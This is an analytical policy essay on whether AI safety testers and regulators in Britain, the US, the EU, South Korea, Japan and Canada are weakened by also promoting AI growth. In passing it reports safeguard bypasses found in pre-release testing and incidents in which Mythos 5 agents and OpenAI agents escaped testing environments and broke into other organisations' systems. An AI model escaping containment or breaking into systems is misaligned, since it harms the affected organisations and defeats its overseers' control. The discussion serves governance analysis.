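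The topics the American institute worked on also changed. In March 2025, before the renaming, *Wired* reported that new instructions to the institute's outside research partners no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. CAISI's new mission emphasised "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These include some of the gravest dangers, but "demonstrable" could exclude risks that nobody can yet show in a test, including a loss of human control over much more capable systems.

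CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reflected both its safety and economic goals. Its testers found that DeepSeek's most secure model went along with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common method of getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That is a useful safety result, but they also compared the models' performance and cost, and Lutnick presented the results as evidence that American AI dominates. The figures may all be accurate, but the economic goal would affect which comparisons CAISI chose to make and publicise, which is harder to spot than a false result.

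CAISI has found faults in American products as well. The same month, OpenAI said CAISI's testers had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could get past its defences about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. So the new mission did not stop CAISI from looking for weaknesses in an American company's product, or keep those weaknesses from becoming public. But OpenAI had already fixed the problem and could present the episode as a success, so publication did it little harm.

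Trump's 2026 executive order on frontier models gave CAISI further tasks. An executive order is a weak foundation for a testing body because the next president can revoke it, and Biden's lasted less than fifteen months. In October 2026, Gizmodo reported that Trump had named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment puts another part of AI policy under an official the president can dismiss at will.

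### A warning from the testers and a ban from the White House

The events of June 2026 showed how little an evaluator can do about its own findings. Anthropic had given the British institute early access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which was essentially Mythos with added safeguards. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a question from a member of the House of Lords, who said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards before the launch, including some that could extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models, but neither confirmed nor denied this account of the results.

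Anthropic's decision may have been reasonable. The institute had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested up to December 2025, so a rule against releasing any model with a known bypass would have blocked the release of all of them. The important questions are how much skill a bypass takes and how much harm it allows. Anthropic answered these itself because nobody in Britain had the power to overrule it.

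The US government did have such a power under trade law. After officials learned of a way round the safeguards, they imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for American AI companies, from using Mythos and Fable (Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, retelling a *Financial Times* report). Another peer said Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic then withdrew the models everywhere for several weeks, including in the United States. It may have done so because a company can't easily check the nationality of everyone who uses its software.

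Export controls are a strange tool for safety because their purpose is to keep technology from foreigners. On paper, these controls left Americans free to use a model that their own government considered unsafe. The European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The technology industry complained that the government had no systematic approach to regulating the most advanced models.

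An independent regulator with a published test might have acted more slowly, but companies would have known in advance which faults would stop a release. The administration's critics could also have judged whether it was applying the same standard to every developer. Still, an administration committed to American dominance in AI took one of the best products of the country's leading AI company off the market, so its economic goals didn't prevent a drastic intervention. It is unclear whether safety alone explains the measure, because it also served national security and kept a powerful tool out of foreign hands.

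In Britain, the peer who had described the test results asked the government to give the institute power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks in their own sectors. The government had given much the same answer in July 2025, when asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. In that reply, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the government first called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and then recommended regulating most systems at the point of use.

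### From the technology department to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT in his first week. According to Verdict, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, along with AI strategy and public-sector use of AI, and oversight of AI regulation went to the business department. The business department also took over AI adoption by companies and work on frontier technologies (Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*).

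Before the move, the institute was part of DSIT, which was also responsible for the AI Opportunities Action Plan and for the special zones meant to attract data centres. The move separated the institute from some of that work, since encouraging companies to use AI is now another department's job. But the institute still shares a department with the officials in charge of public-sector adoption. If it found a dangerous fault in a model that the Cabinet Office wanted every ministry to use, the same department would be responsible for both issuing the warning and buying the model.

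The separation is also incomplete at ministerial level. The Commons science committee's September letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), addressed him as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. He therefore speaks for the testers while serving in the department that seeks investment. Ball questions how much of the government's scattered AI work Narayan can oversee day to day.

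The committee also worried about Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan and had advised the previous prime minister on AI. He was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while staying on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. The committee called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford doesn't run the institute, but officials can see that an AI company may one day offer them a job. The theory of career concerns suggests this could make some of them gentler with the companies, but it could also make them keener to build a reputation for rigorous testing.

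Moving closer to the prime minister has given the institute more influence. Burnham has put the AI minister at the Cabinet table, and the institute now briefs him directly. It also received an extra £120 million in the October package. The Treasury justified the package partly as a way to give investors confidence, and announced the institute's money alongside £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. But the extra money makes it less likely that growth work will take staff from safety testing, and the size of the increase makes it unlikely that the government wants to sideline the institute.

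An institute can have influence with ministers without being accountable to Parliament. In July the Commons business committee asked to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, complained in September that the institute had not confirmed the request for almost two months, and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute was changing departments at the time, so disorganisation is a more likely explanation than secrecy. But Parliament is one of the few outside bodies that could discover whether ministers were discouraging awkward findings, and it can't do this without talking to the testers.

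### Who kept Mythos 5.1 from the British testers?

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a small group of approved partners. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the British institute had not tested the model, and this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The first reports treated this as the company's decision. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model.

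Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to do this, but had no confirmation. Anthropic wouldn't comment to the *Financial Times*, though it had said it was "coordinating" with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The institute then said in a published letter that no organisation outside the United States had the model, so Anthropic had not singled out Britain.

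Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 25 September 2026). The companies were to wait until the US government had tested the models itself (The Tribune, *Build machines that serve us*). Politico's sources were a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, both anonymous.

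The British institute regained access to new AI models in October. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which follows a *Telegraph* story, reports that the White House reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. It also reports that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 because of an earlier White House request. Infosecurity Magazine describes the earlier policy as a block on all testers outside the United States. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

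I think US policy is the better explanation, because it accounts for both the exclusion of every foreign organisation and the return of access after British ministers negotiated with Washington. Anthropic still formally made the decision, since a White House request is not a legal order. But it had strong reasons to comply, having lost two products to export controls three months earlier and being about to sell shares to the public.

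OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told LBC (*PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*). That fits the explanation above less well, because OpenAI would probably have refused too if the White House had already banned all foreign testing. The request may have come after those tests, or applied to Anthropic first. Nobody has published it, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan also didn't name every model the institute was testing, so it is unclear from his announcement whether the institute has ever had access to Mythos 5.1.

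Losing access to models damaged the institute's work more than its new name had, because testers can't report a fault in a model they haven't seen. A foreign government's policy caused the loss, and no British rule on appointments or budgets would have prevented it. Narayan warned that a country dependent on someone else's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The remedy also made the institute more dependent on British ministers. Narayan said the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the developers, at a gathering in Scotland and at the United Nations, to keep access open. A damaging report about one of those developers would have been awkward during those talks. I've seen no evidence that the institute delayed one. But if the institute had a legal right of access to every model on the British market, it would have relied less on ministers'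 diplomacy, at least for released models, and ministers would have had less opportunity to ask for discretion in return.

### Has the institute softened its findings?

The institute's published work gives little sign that it has. Its Frontier AI Trends Report came out in December 2025, ten months after the renaming. In DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government acknowledged that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way, and that models were helping non-experts do laboratory work they could not have done before. The report also found that the time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's safeguards had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement.

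The government's announcement of these findings is more positive than the findings themselves. It mentions the bypasses in half a sentence, then adds that "huge strides are being made". The government also promises that the work will help AI deliver growth and jobs. This affects only the presentation, and readers could still find the bad news. The institute made no policy recommendations in the report, which limits how far it can embarrass ministers. But that is normal for an evaluator and doesn't show that anyone prevented it from making recommendations.

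In April 2026 ministers told companies, in *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, that the institute had found Anthropic's first Mythos model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. The institute also estimated that such capabilities were now doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. Anthropic was by then a government partner. Later that year the institute published a post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, after Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped their testing environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

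The strongest evidence came at the end of November, when Burnham quoted the institute's letter briefing him on the risks. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). It told him that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI was much closer to improving itself without human involvement.

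According to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, the institute also told Burnham that current safety tests had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence they would work for much more capable systems. It would not have volunteered this if it existed to reassure investors. Most of the letter concerns a loss of human control, so it is also hard to argue that the word "security" had confined the institute to hackers and weapons.

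Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (1 December). His request is evidence that he didn't want to hide the risks, but it also suggests that he decides when the public sees the institute's advice to him. The warning helped Burnham, who was about to take over the presidency of the G20 and wanted an international agreement on AI safety. This episode doesn't show whether he would have published a letter that criticised a British investment deal.

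Judging the institute by what it publishes can miss findings it has withheld. Suppose, hypothetically, that it finds serious faults in ten models and publishes its findings on eight, leaving out the two whose developers are negotiating with the government over data centres. Outsiders would see a steady flow of critical reports and conclude that nobody was interfering. A complete list of the models the institute has tested, with the dates on which it finished each test and published the results, would be better evidence. If reports on companies with investment deals took longer to appear or left out more, the pattern might show. For now, the published record is good evidence that the institute's work is not being censored across the board, but only weak evidence that companies don't receive occasional favours.

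### The new powers would go to the government

In October 2026 the British government moved to create its first legal powers aimed at AI developers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament, would mainly tighten the rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

In his 12 October speech announcing the return of access, Narayan also promised to change the bill to deal with AI. Critics found the promise vague. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). A week later the government tabled an amendment that addressed at least part of her complaint.

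The extent of the bill's powers is disputed. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical account, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and sanction those that refuse. A developer could come under the bill if an energy company or data centre used its model, because the developer might then count as a critical supplier. The government describes a narrower aim, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* summarises as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from happening again.

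Both descriptions could be accurate, since a government may take wide powers and intend to use them narrowly. Ministers will set out the details in secondary legislation after consulting the industry. In *Cyber security*, Miller, who works for a security firm and wants stricter rules, says the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When MPs debated the bill in late November, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the minister for an example of what this would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

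If the powers apply only after an incident, they are more like an accident investigator's than a licensing body's. The government could find out why an agent had broken into a hospital's systems, but it might not be able to demand tests before the developer released the agent. Under Smith's broader reading, the government could demand tests earlier, and the institute would have legal backing for something like the access it now gets by agreement.

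In either case, the amendment would give the powers to the government, so the ministers who want AI investment would also decide whether to inspect or penalise a company. A minister could be lenient with a developer that was about to build in Britain, or punish one that had chosen France as a warning to others. Ministers would at least be answerable for the choice, which is an advantage over quiet pressure on an official. But governments usually create independent regulators to avoid these short-term temptations.

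Smith worries instead that stronger powers will make Britain lose access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The gap between the UK and the EU is small and may have causes other than regulation. Still, a developer that dislikes an inspection can launch elsewhere, and Britain has no frontier developer of its own that would have to stay.

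The bill was not yet law on 1 December, when Downing Street said that the government would pass it and would table a further amendment on whether the bill's rules should cover government services. In a November report, the business committee called for a separate statutory regulator and noted that the institute still depends on voluntary cooperation (Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). Parliament's human rights committee had recommended putting the institute itself on a statutory basis, but the government made no commitment to do so (Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*). Even if the bill passes, a prime minister could therefore still rename the institute, move it or change its topics without asking Parliament.

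## How do the EU, South Korea, Japan and Canada combine promoting AI with policing it?

The EU's AI Office has powers that the British and American testing institutes lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models, test those models and start proceedings that can end in a fine. It must also help the European AI industry grow. South Korea has made one ministry responsible for both promoting and policing AI. Japan's AI law mainly promotes AI. Canada planned to put an AI regulator inside its industry ministry, but the bill lapsed in 2025.

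### One office for enforcement and industrial policy

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that national authorities oversee most AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, while the European Commission alone oversees general-purpose models. Developers don't need a licence to release a model. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must evaluate the model and assess that risk. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw the model.

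The AI Office does this work for the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), it is part of the digital policy department, DG CONNECT, and follows that department's annual plan. It develops tests for models, monitors unforeseen risks, investigates possible infringements and helps to prepare the Commission's decisions. It must also "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI that contributes to the EU's competitiveness and growth. This is a mandate to promote AI, though it is limited to trustworthy AI. The decision lists the economic tasks as "additional", but doesn't specify which tasks take priority when they conflict.

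The AI Office's operating costs come from the AI part of the Digital Europe Programme, which also funds AI adoption, so money spent on testing models is not available for promotion. The Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar choice when it took money from safety research to pay for its breeder reactor. There is no sign that the AI Office has done the same, but DG CONNECT could shift money in either direction without asking a separate safety body.

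The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units. One handles AI safety and another handles regulation and compliance. The other four cover research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission's page gives a total of more than 125. On either figure, about three in ten work in the safety unit.

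Separate units should help, as Carrigan argued about the American offshore drilling agency, but these units share leaders. Even the office's new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, will advise on innovation and adoption as well as on testing models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

How much the mandates conflict depends on whom the office promotes. Much of its economic work aims to get hospitals, manufacturers and public bodies to use AI, and most of the companies with the most advanced models are American. The office therefore usually avoids the conflict that Carrigan found most harmful, which is helping the companies it may have to restrain. Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose models, is an exception because European politicians want it to succeed and the office has to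 police it. Promoting adoption also creates an indirect conflict, because if the office had spent two years encouraging hospitals to use software built on an American model, withdrawing that model would undo its own work.

### More power for the office, less for some of the rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to the AI Act called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The AI Office's website lists the Omnibus under "Initiatives promoting the development and adoption of AI", so the office was presenting a change to the rules it enforces as a way to help the industry.

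But another explanation for the delay is that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. The Omnibus also kept the start date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which are the rules that matter most for catastrophic risks.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extended the AI Office's oversight to most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the office oversees a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, but a national authority oversees one that a travel company builds on the same model. The office can inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding, and impose fines.

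Some of these systems will need an outside assessment before they go on sale, and the Commission will be responsible for it. This is closer to licensing than anything in the rules for models. An official who delays an assessment also delays the roll-out that the office has to speed up.

One provision makes it a little harder for the AI Office to spare a company by quietly doing nothing. If a national authority asks the office to act on a system, the office has four months to tell that authority that it will act or explain why it will not. It does not have to explain itself to the public.

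Several governments, including Italy's and Germany's, resisted the transfer of power (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*). The final version left national governments in charge of some of the most sensitive areas, including law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

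### Should the office become an agency?

While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, members of the European Parliament proposed an AI Office with its own legal personality, money and staff. Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU's AI Rulebook* describes the proposed office as independent but accountable to the Parliament and to national governments. Conservative members had previously opposed an AI agency because of its cost. The EU eventually set up an office inside the Commission.

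The question came up again in December 2025, when national officials asked whether the office would be independent enough for its new powers. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission replied that the office didn't need to become an agency, because the Commission already enforces competition law and other digital laws. It added that the office would have the powers of a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale, but would not be one, so the independence requirements for such authorities did not apply to it.

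That last point may be right in law, but it doesn't address the worry. The final regulation gives the office "the same role and responsibility as a market surveillance authority", so it would face the same temptations as one.

The comparison with competition law is better but imperfect, because the Commission's competition department is separate from its department for industry, whereas DG CONNECT both promotes AI and polices it. In DG CONNECT's favour, it also enforces the EU's rules for online platforms, and the Commission fined X €120 million under those rules in December 2025 despite American objections. But X is not a European company, so the fine is weak evidence of how the Commission would treat one.

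The Commission could have made a stronger argument from the EU treaties, which forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments. Majone worried that national regulators would go easy on domestic firms. A French minister who wanted leniency for Mistral would have less influence over an office in Brussels than over one in Paris. But the rule doesn't protect the office from the commissioners, who have their own plans for European industry. In *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, Satariano and Kang describe a planning meeting in September 2026 at which Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's new AI adviser and the chair of Siemens, talked about using AI for economic gain while others raised safety risks. It is normal for political leaders to discuss both, but no law separates the AI Office from whichever side wins.

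Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, has asked the Commission to guarantee the office "operational independence", political backing and more technical staff (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*). Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A separate agency would help more with independence than with political backing or staffing. It would still need engineers, and might find them harder to recruit in its first years.

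### Four months of enforcement

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set asked about security, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

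This is a reasonably quick start, but asking questions is the easiest stage because it puts little burden on the industry. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, remembers the supervision before August as "very cooperative". The office will find it harder to decide whether to open proceedings when an answer is unsatisfactory.

An early test of the Commission's independence came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a restricted testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to Uuk's summary of *New York Times* reporting, it was unclear whether the law covered the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Commission could have relied on that exemption to avoid a dispute. Instead, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. A regulator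 keen to please developers would be unlikely to volunteer that reading, but the Commission has not yet shown that it will act on it.

According to the same reporting, fears about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation, and shortages of staff and money hampered enforcement. These causes are hard to separate, because a government worried about competitiveness may also be slow to hire inspectors. In 2025 the Commission estimated that the tasks it was proposing to take over would need 53 more full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from elsewhere. It estimated that leaving the work to national authorities would take 117. The final regulation calls for "adequate" resources only in its preamble, which is not binding.

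Legal powers also don't guarantee access to a model. Virkkunen had promised that access would become mandatory in August where necessary, but the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export controls. An EU official admitted in October that this could happen again. If a developer keeps a model off the European market, the office has little to threaten the developer with.

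### What Article 70 asks of national authorities

Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". It also requires governments to give them enough money and expert staff. The independence rule covers how authorities act, but it doesn't require a fixed term for the head, forbid instructions from ministers or keep the authority out of a ministry that promotes AI.

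EU data protection law is much stricter. It requires data protection authorities to have "complete independence" and forbids them to take instructions from anyone. The AI Act applies a similar standard only to the authorities that oversee some sensitive uses, such as AI in policing and migration. A group of organisations led by BEUC, a European consumer body, asked the Commission in a letter for independent authorities (CAIDP Europe's *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*).

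Italy did nearly the opposite in its 2025 AI law, which designated two government agencies as the country's AI authorities. The Agency for Digital Italy promotes AI innovation and also approves the bodies that will check high-risk systems. The National Cybersecurity Agency inspects AI systems and fines companies, and must also promote AI for cybersecurity. The prime minister appoints and can remove the cybersecurity agency's director. Despite this promotional mandate and political control, Italy can still claim to satisfy Article 70 until somebody shows that a particular decision was biased.

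Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, planned to divide the work more. Existing regulators for finance, data protection and other sectors would do most of the enforcement. A new AI Office of Ireland, an independent statutory body under the enterprise department, would coordinate them. To encourage innovation, it would also run a "sandbox", where companies try out AI systems under supervision. This is a mild form of promotion, and the office would not usually decide on penalties.

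The German cabinet approved a bill in February 2026 that gave the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates energy, telecoms and railways. The bill's title combines "market surveillance" with "innovation promotion". The bill set up an independent chamber within the agency for the most sensitive uses, evidently because the cabinet thought the ordinary arrangements were not independent enough for them. The agency's independence has been disputed before. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that German law had let the government settle questions about energy network charges that EU law reserved for the regulator.

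All three countries at least made a choice. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, but by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states. Estonia still had no AI supervision framework in November, when the Commission pressed it to develop one quickly. Its minister for digital affairs, Liisa Pakosta, would prefer one central EU authority (ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*). This makes sense for a country of 1.4 million people, since a national authority with five experts could be fully independent and still unable to check much. But a central authority would also give more of the work to an office with a mandate to promote AI.

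### South Korea puts both jobs under one minister

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its full title covers both the development of AI and the establishment of trust in it. The Ministry of Science and ICT is mainly responsible for both. It draws up a national AI plan every three years and supports data centres, training data and AI companies. It also enforces the law's safety and transparency rules. Developers must manage the risks of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and companies have extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and lending.

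The ministry can investigate a company, order it to fix a violation and fine it up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. That fine would matter to a small startup, but a large developer spends more than that on a few hours of training, so the order to fix a violation is the more serious power.

Korea has gone further than the EU in supporting the companies it regulates. In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, including ones led by Naver, LG and SK Telecom, to build Korean foundation models, the large models on which other AI products run. It promised them computing power and planned to drop the weaker teams in stages, so it has a public stake in the success of particular developers. If one of the winners later built a model with a serious fault, the officials investigating it would work for the minister whose project had paid for it.

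Early enforcement has been deliberately gentle. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for fines and said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. It opened a help desk for companies instead. If it keeps to the grace period, the first fine can't come before late January 2027.

Ministries with no promotional role also give companies time to adapt to new laws, so the grace period is weak evidence of capture. The limit on investigations is more worrying, because a ministry that waits for a death before investigating loses the chance to find a fault earlier. It could postpone fines and still inspect companies to learn which ones are careless.

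South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI, is part of a state electronics research institute. The ministry that oversees the research institute also promotes AI, enforces the AI rules and chose the national AI developers. A Safety Institute tester with concerns would therefore be reporting to the minister responsible for all three.

### Japan relies on cooperation

Japan's AI law, which passed in May 2025 and came fully into force that September, hardly creates a regulator. It set up an AI headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister, to plan research, investment and the use of AI. The government can look into cases where AI has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the law doesn't fine those that don't.

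Japan's approach leaves little to enforce, which removes much of the conflict between promotion and enforcement. Other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply. The government can also embarrass a company that ignores its advice. This may matter a lot to Japanese companies that deal with ministries regularly, but it will probably matter less to a foreign developer.

In January 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from making sexualised images of real people. Grok's developer restricted the feature at around the same time, but governments with the power to impose fines were also pressing it, so it is hard to judge whether Japan's request would have achieved anything on its own.

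Japan's AI Safety Institute has been testing AI and writing guidance since February 2024. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The same ministry housed Japan's nuclear safety agency before the Fukushima disaster. The parallel is limited because the nuclear agency had legal power over plants and failed to use it, while the institute has no such power. The parallel would be much closer if Japan gave the institute enforcement powers and kept it under the ministry.

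### Canada's commissioner inside the industry ministry

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have made the minister for innovation, science and industry responsible for enforcing it. The minister could have demanded records, ordered audits, and stopped a company from using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister would have chosen a senior official of the same ministry as AI and Data Commissioner to help with enforcement.

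Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, told the parliamentary committee studying the bill that he thought it would be healthier to keep the regulator out of any single ministry. In his testimony, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he said the ministry had an innovation mission, "which is really about the economy growing thanks to technology", but that governing AI also had to cover harms, national security and foreign affairs. He admitted that he didn't know how to set up such a regulator properly.

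Sam Andrey, a policy researcher, raised a different concern with the same committee, that the regulator was "so deeply embedded within the department". According to openparliament.ca, he suggested that Parliament could appoint the commissioner, or that the existing privacy commissioner could take on the job, although AI's risks go well beyond privacy. At the very least, he wanted the cabinet to make the appointment, which the bill did not require, because that would bring some rules and accountability.

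Bengio was mostly objecting to the ministry's purpose, and Andrey to the minister's control. Fixing one would not have fixed the other.

The government answered that policy and enforcement needed to work closely together while AI and its rules were so new, and that the commissioner's work would be separate from the ministry's other activities. Keeping policy and enforcement together has some merit, because officials who see how a rule works in practice can correct it sooner, and Canada might have had trouble finding enough experts for two bodies. In late 2023 the minister proposed amendments to strengthen the commissioner's role, but kept the commissioner inside the ministry.

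Parliament hadn't settled the argument by January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and suspended the session, which ended the bill. Disputes over the commissioner were one of several reasons the bill moved slowly, so its end doesn't show that the design was unworkable. Taylor Owen, a Canadian scholar of technology policy, has since told MPs that he doubts Canada will return to a single AI regulator. In his testimony, available on openparliament.ca, he said he expects different bodies to oversee different kinds of AI, with an online harms regulator covering consumer products.

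### How the four compare

| | Who enforces | What else that body must do | Who can instruct it | What enforcement has followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (general-purpose models) | The AI Office, for the Commission | Support AI development, adoption and competitiveness | The Commission's leadership, but not national governments | More than 30 requests for information by October 2026 |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Plan and fund the AI industry, including chosen developers | The minister runs it, under the president | At least a year without fines, and investigations only in exceptional cases |
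| Japan | The government, through guidance and advice | Promote AI research, investment and use | The prime minister and cabinet | Requests to companies, with no fines under the AI law |
| Canada (proposed) | The industry minister, with a commissioner's help | Support innovation and economic growth | The minister | None, because the bill died |

The record is too short to show whether promotion has weakened enforcement in any of the four. The EU's AI Office has had its powers for four months, Korea's grace period has not ended, and Canada never created its proposed commissioner. Japan may have decided against fines because it wanted to promote AI, but the legislature made that choice, not a regulator.

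A slow start to enforcement wouldn't prove much about a regulator's independence. Ireland's data protection authority is legally independent and has no duty to promote technology companies, yet it didn't fine a large one until more than two and a half years after the EU's privacy law took effect. That fine, against Twitter, was only €450,000.

Better evidence would come from comparing how a regulator treats companies it supports with how it treats similar ones it doesn't. This would mean checking whether Korea's ministry investigates its chosen developers as readily as foreign ones, and comparing the EU's treatment of Mistral with its treatment of American companies whose models carry similar risks. Both comparisons involve very few companies, so a single lenient decision could easily have an innocent explanation. The AI Office could make the EU comparison easier by publishing which companies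 it has questioned and how each case ended, but so far it has not publicly named the recipients of its safety requests.

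## How could a government pursue both safety and growth without weakening the regulator?

The EU and South Korea each made one body responsible for both promoting and policing AI. A government that wants both growth and safety has other options. It can give the job of promoting growth to another body, rank growth below safety, limit ministers' power over the regulator, or publish enough for outsiders to notice when something goes wrong. These options address different failures, and all have drawbacks.

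### Where to put the growth work

Under full separation, an investment office tries to attract AI companies, a safety regulator licenses them, and the two answer to different ministers. A regulator with no development projects of its own has less reason to divert money from safety, as the Atomic Energy Commission did to develop reactors. But the country pays for two sets of experts, and the law needs to require the investment office to tell the regulator what it learns about planned models.

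Someone also has to settle disputes between a body that promotes safety and one that promotes growth. In Britain this could be the new Cabinet committee on AI, which Andy Burnham will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Separating the two bodies would achieve very little if the committee considered individual licences as well as national rules.

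A legislature could instead put safety first and make growth a secondary objective. The growth objective would discourage the regulator from taking twelve weeks over tests it could do equally well in eight. The British record suggests that such an objective is much milder than a promotional mandate, but it still leaves officials some room to decide what is compatible with safety.

A narrowly worded law could apply the growth objective only to how the regulator works, such as how fast it answers applicants and how clearly it writes guidance, and exclude the decision on whether a model passes. The regulator might then refuse a model whose benefits far outweighed a small risk, unless the safety standard itself took benefits into account.

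A government could compromise by putting safety and growth in separate divisions of one body. The divisions could share what they know, but they would also have the same head and budget. A legislature could give the safety division its own budget and let its director refuse a licence without the head's agreement, but the result would be close to two separate bodies with a shared payroll.

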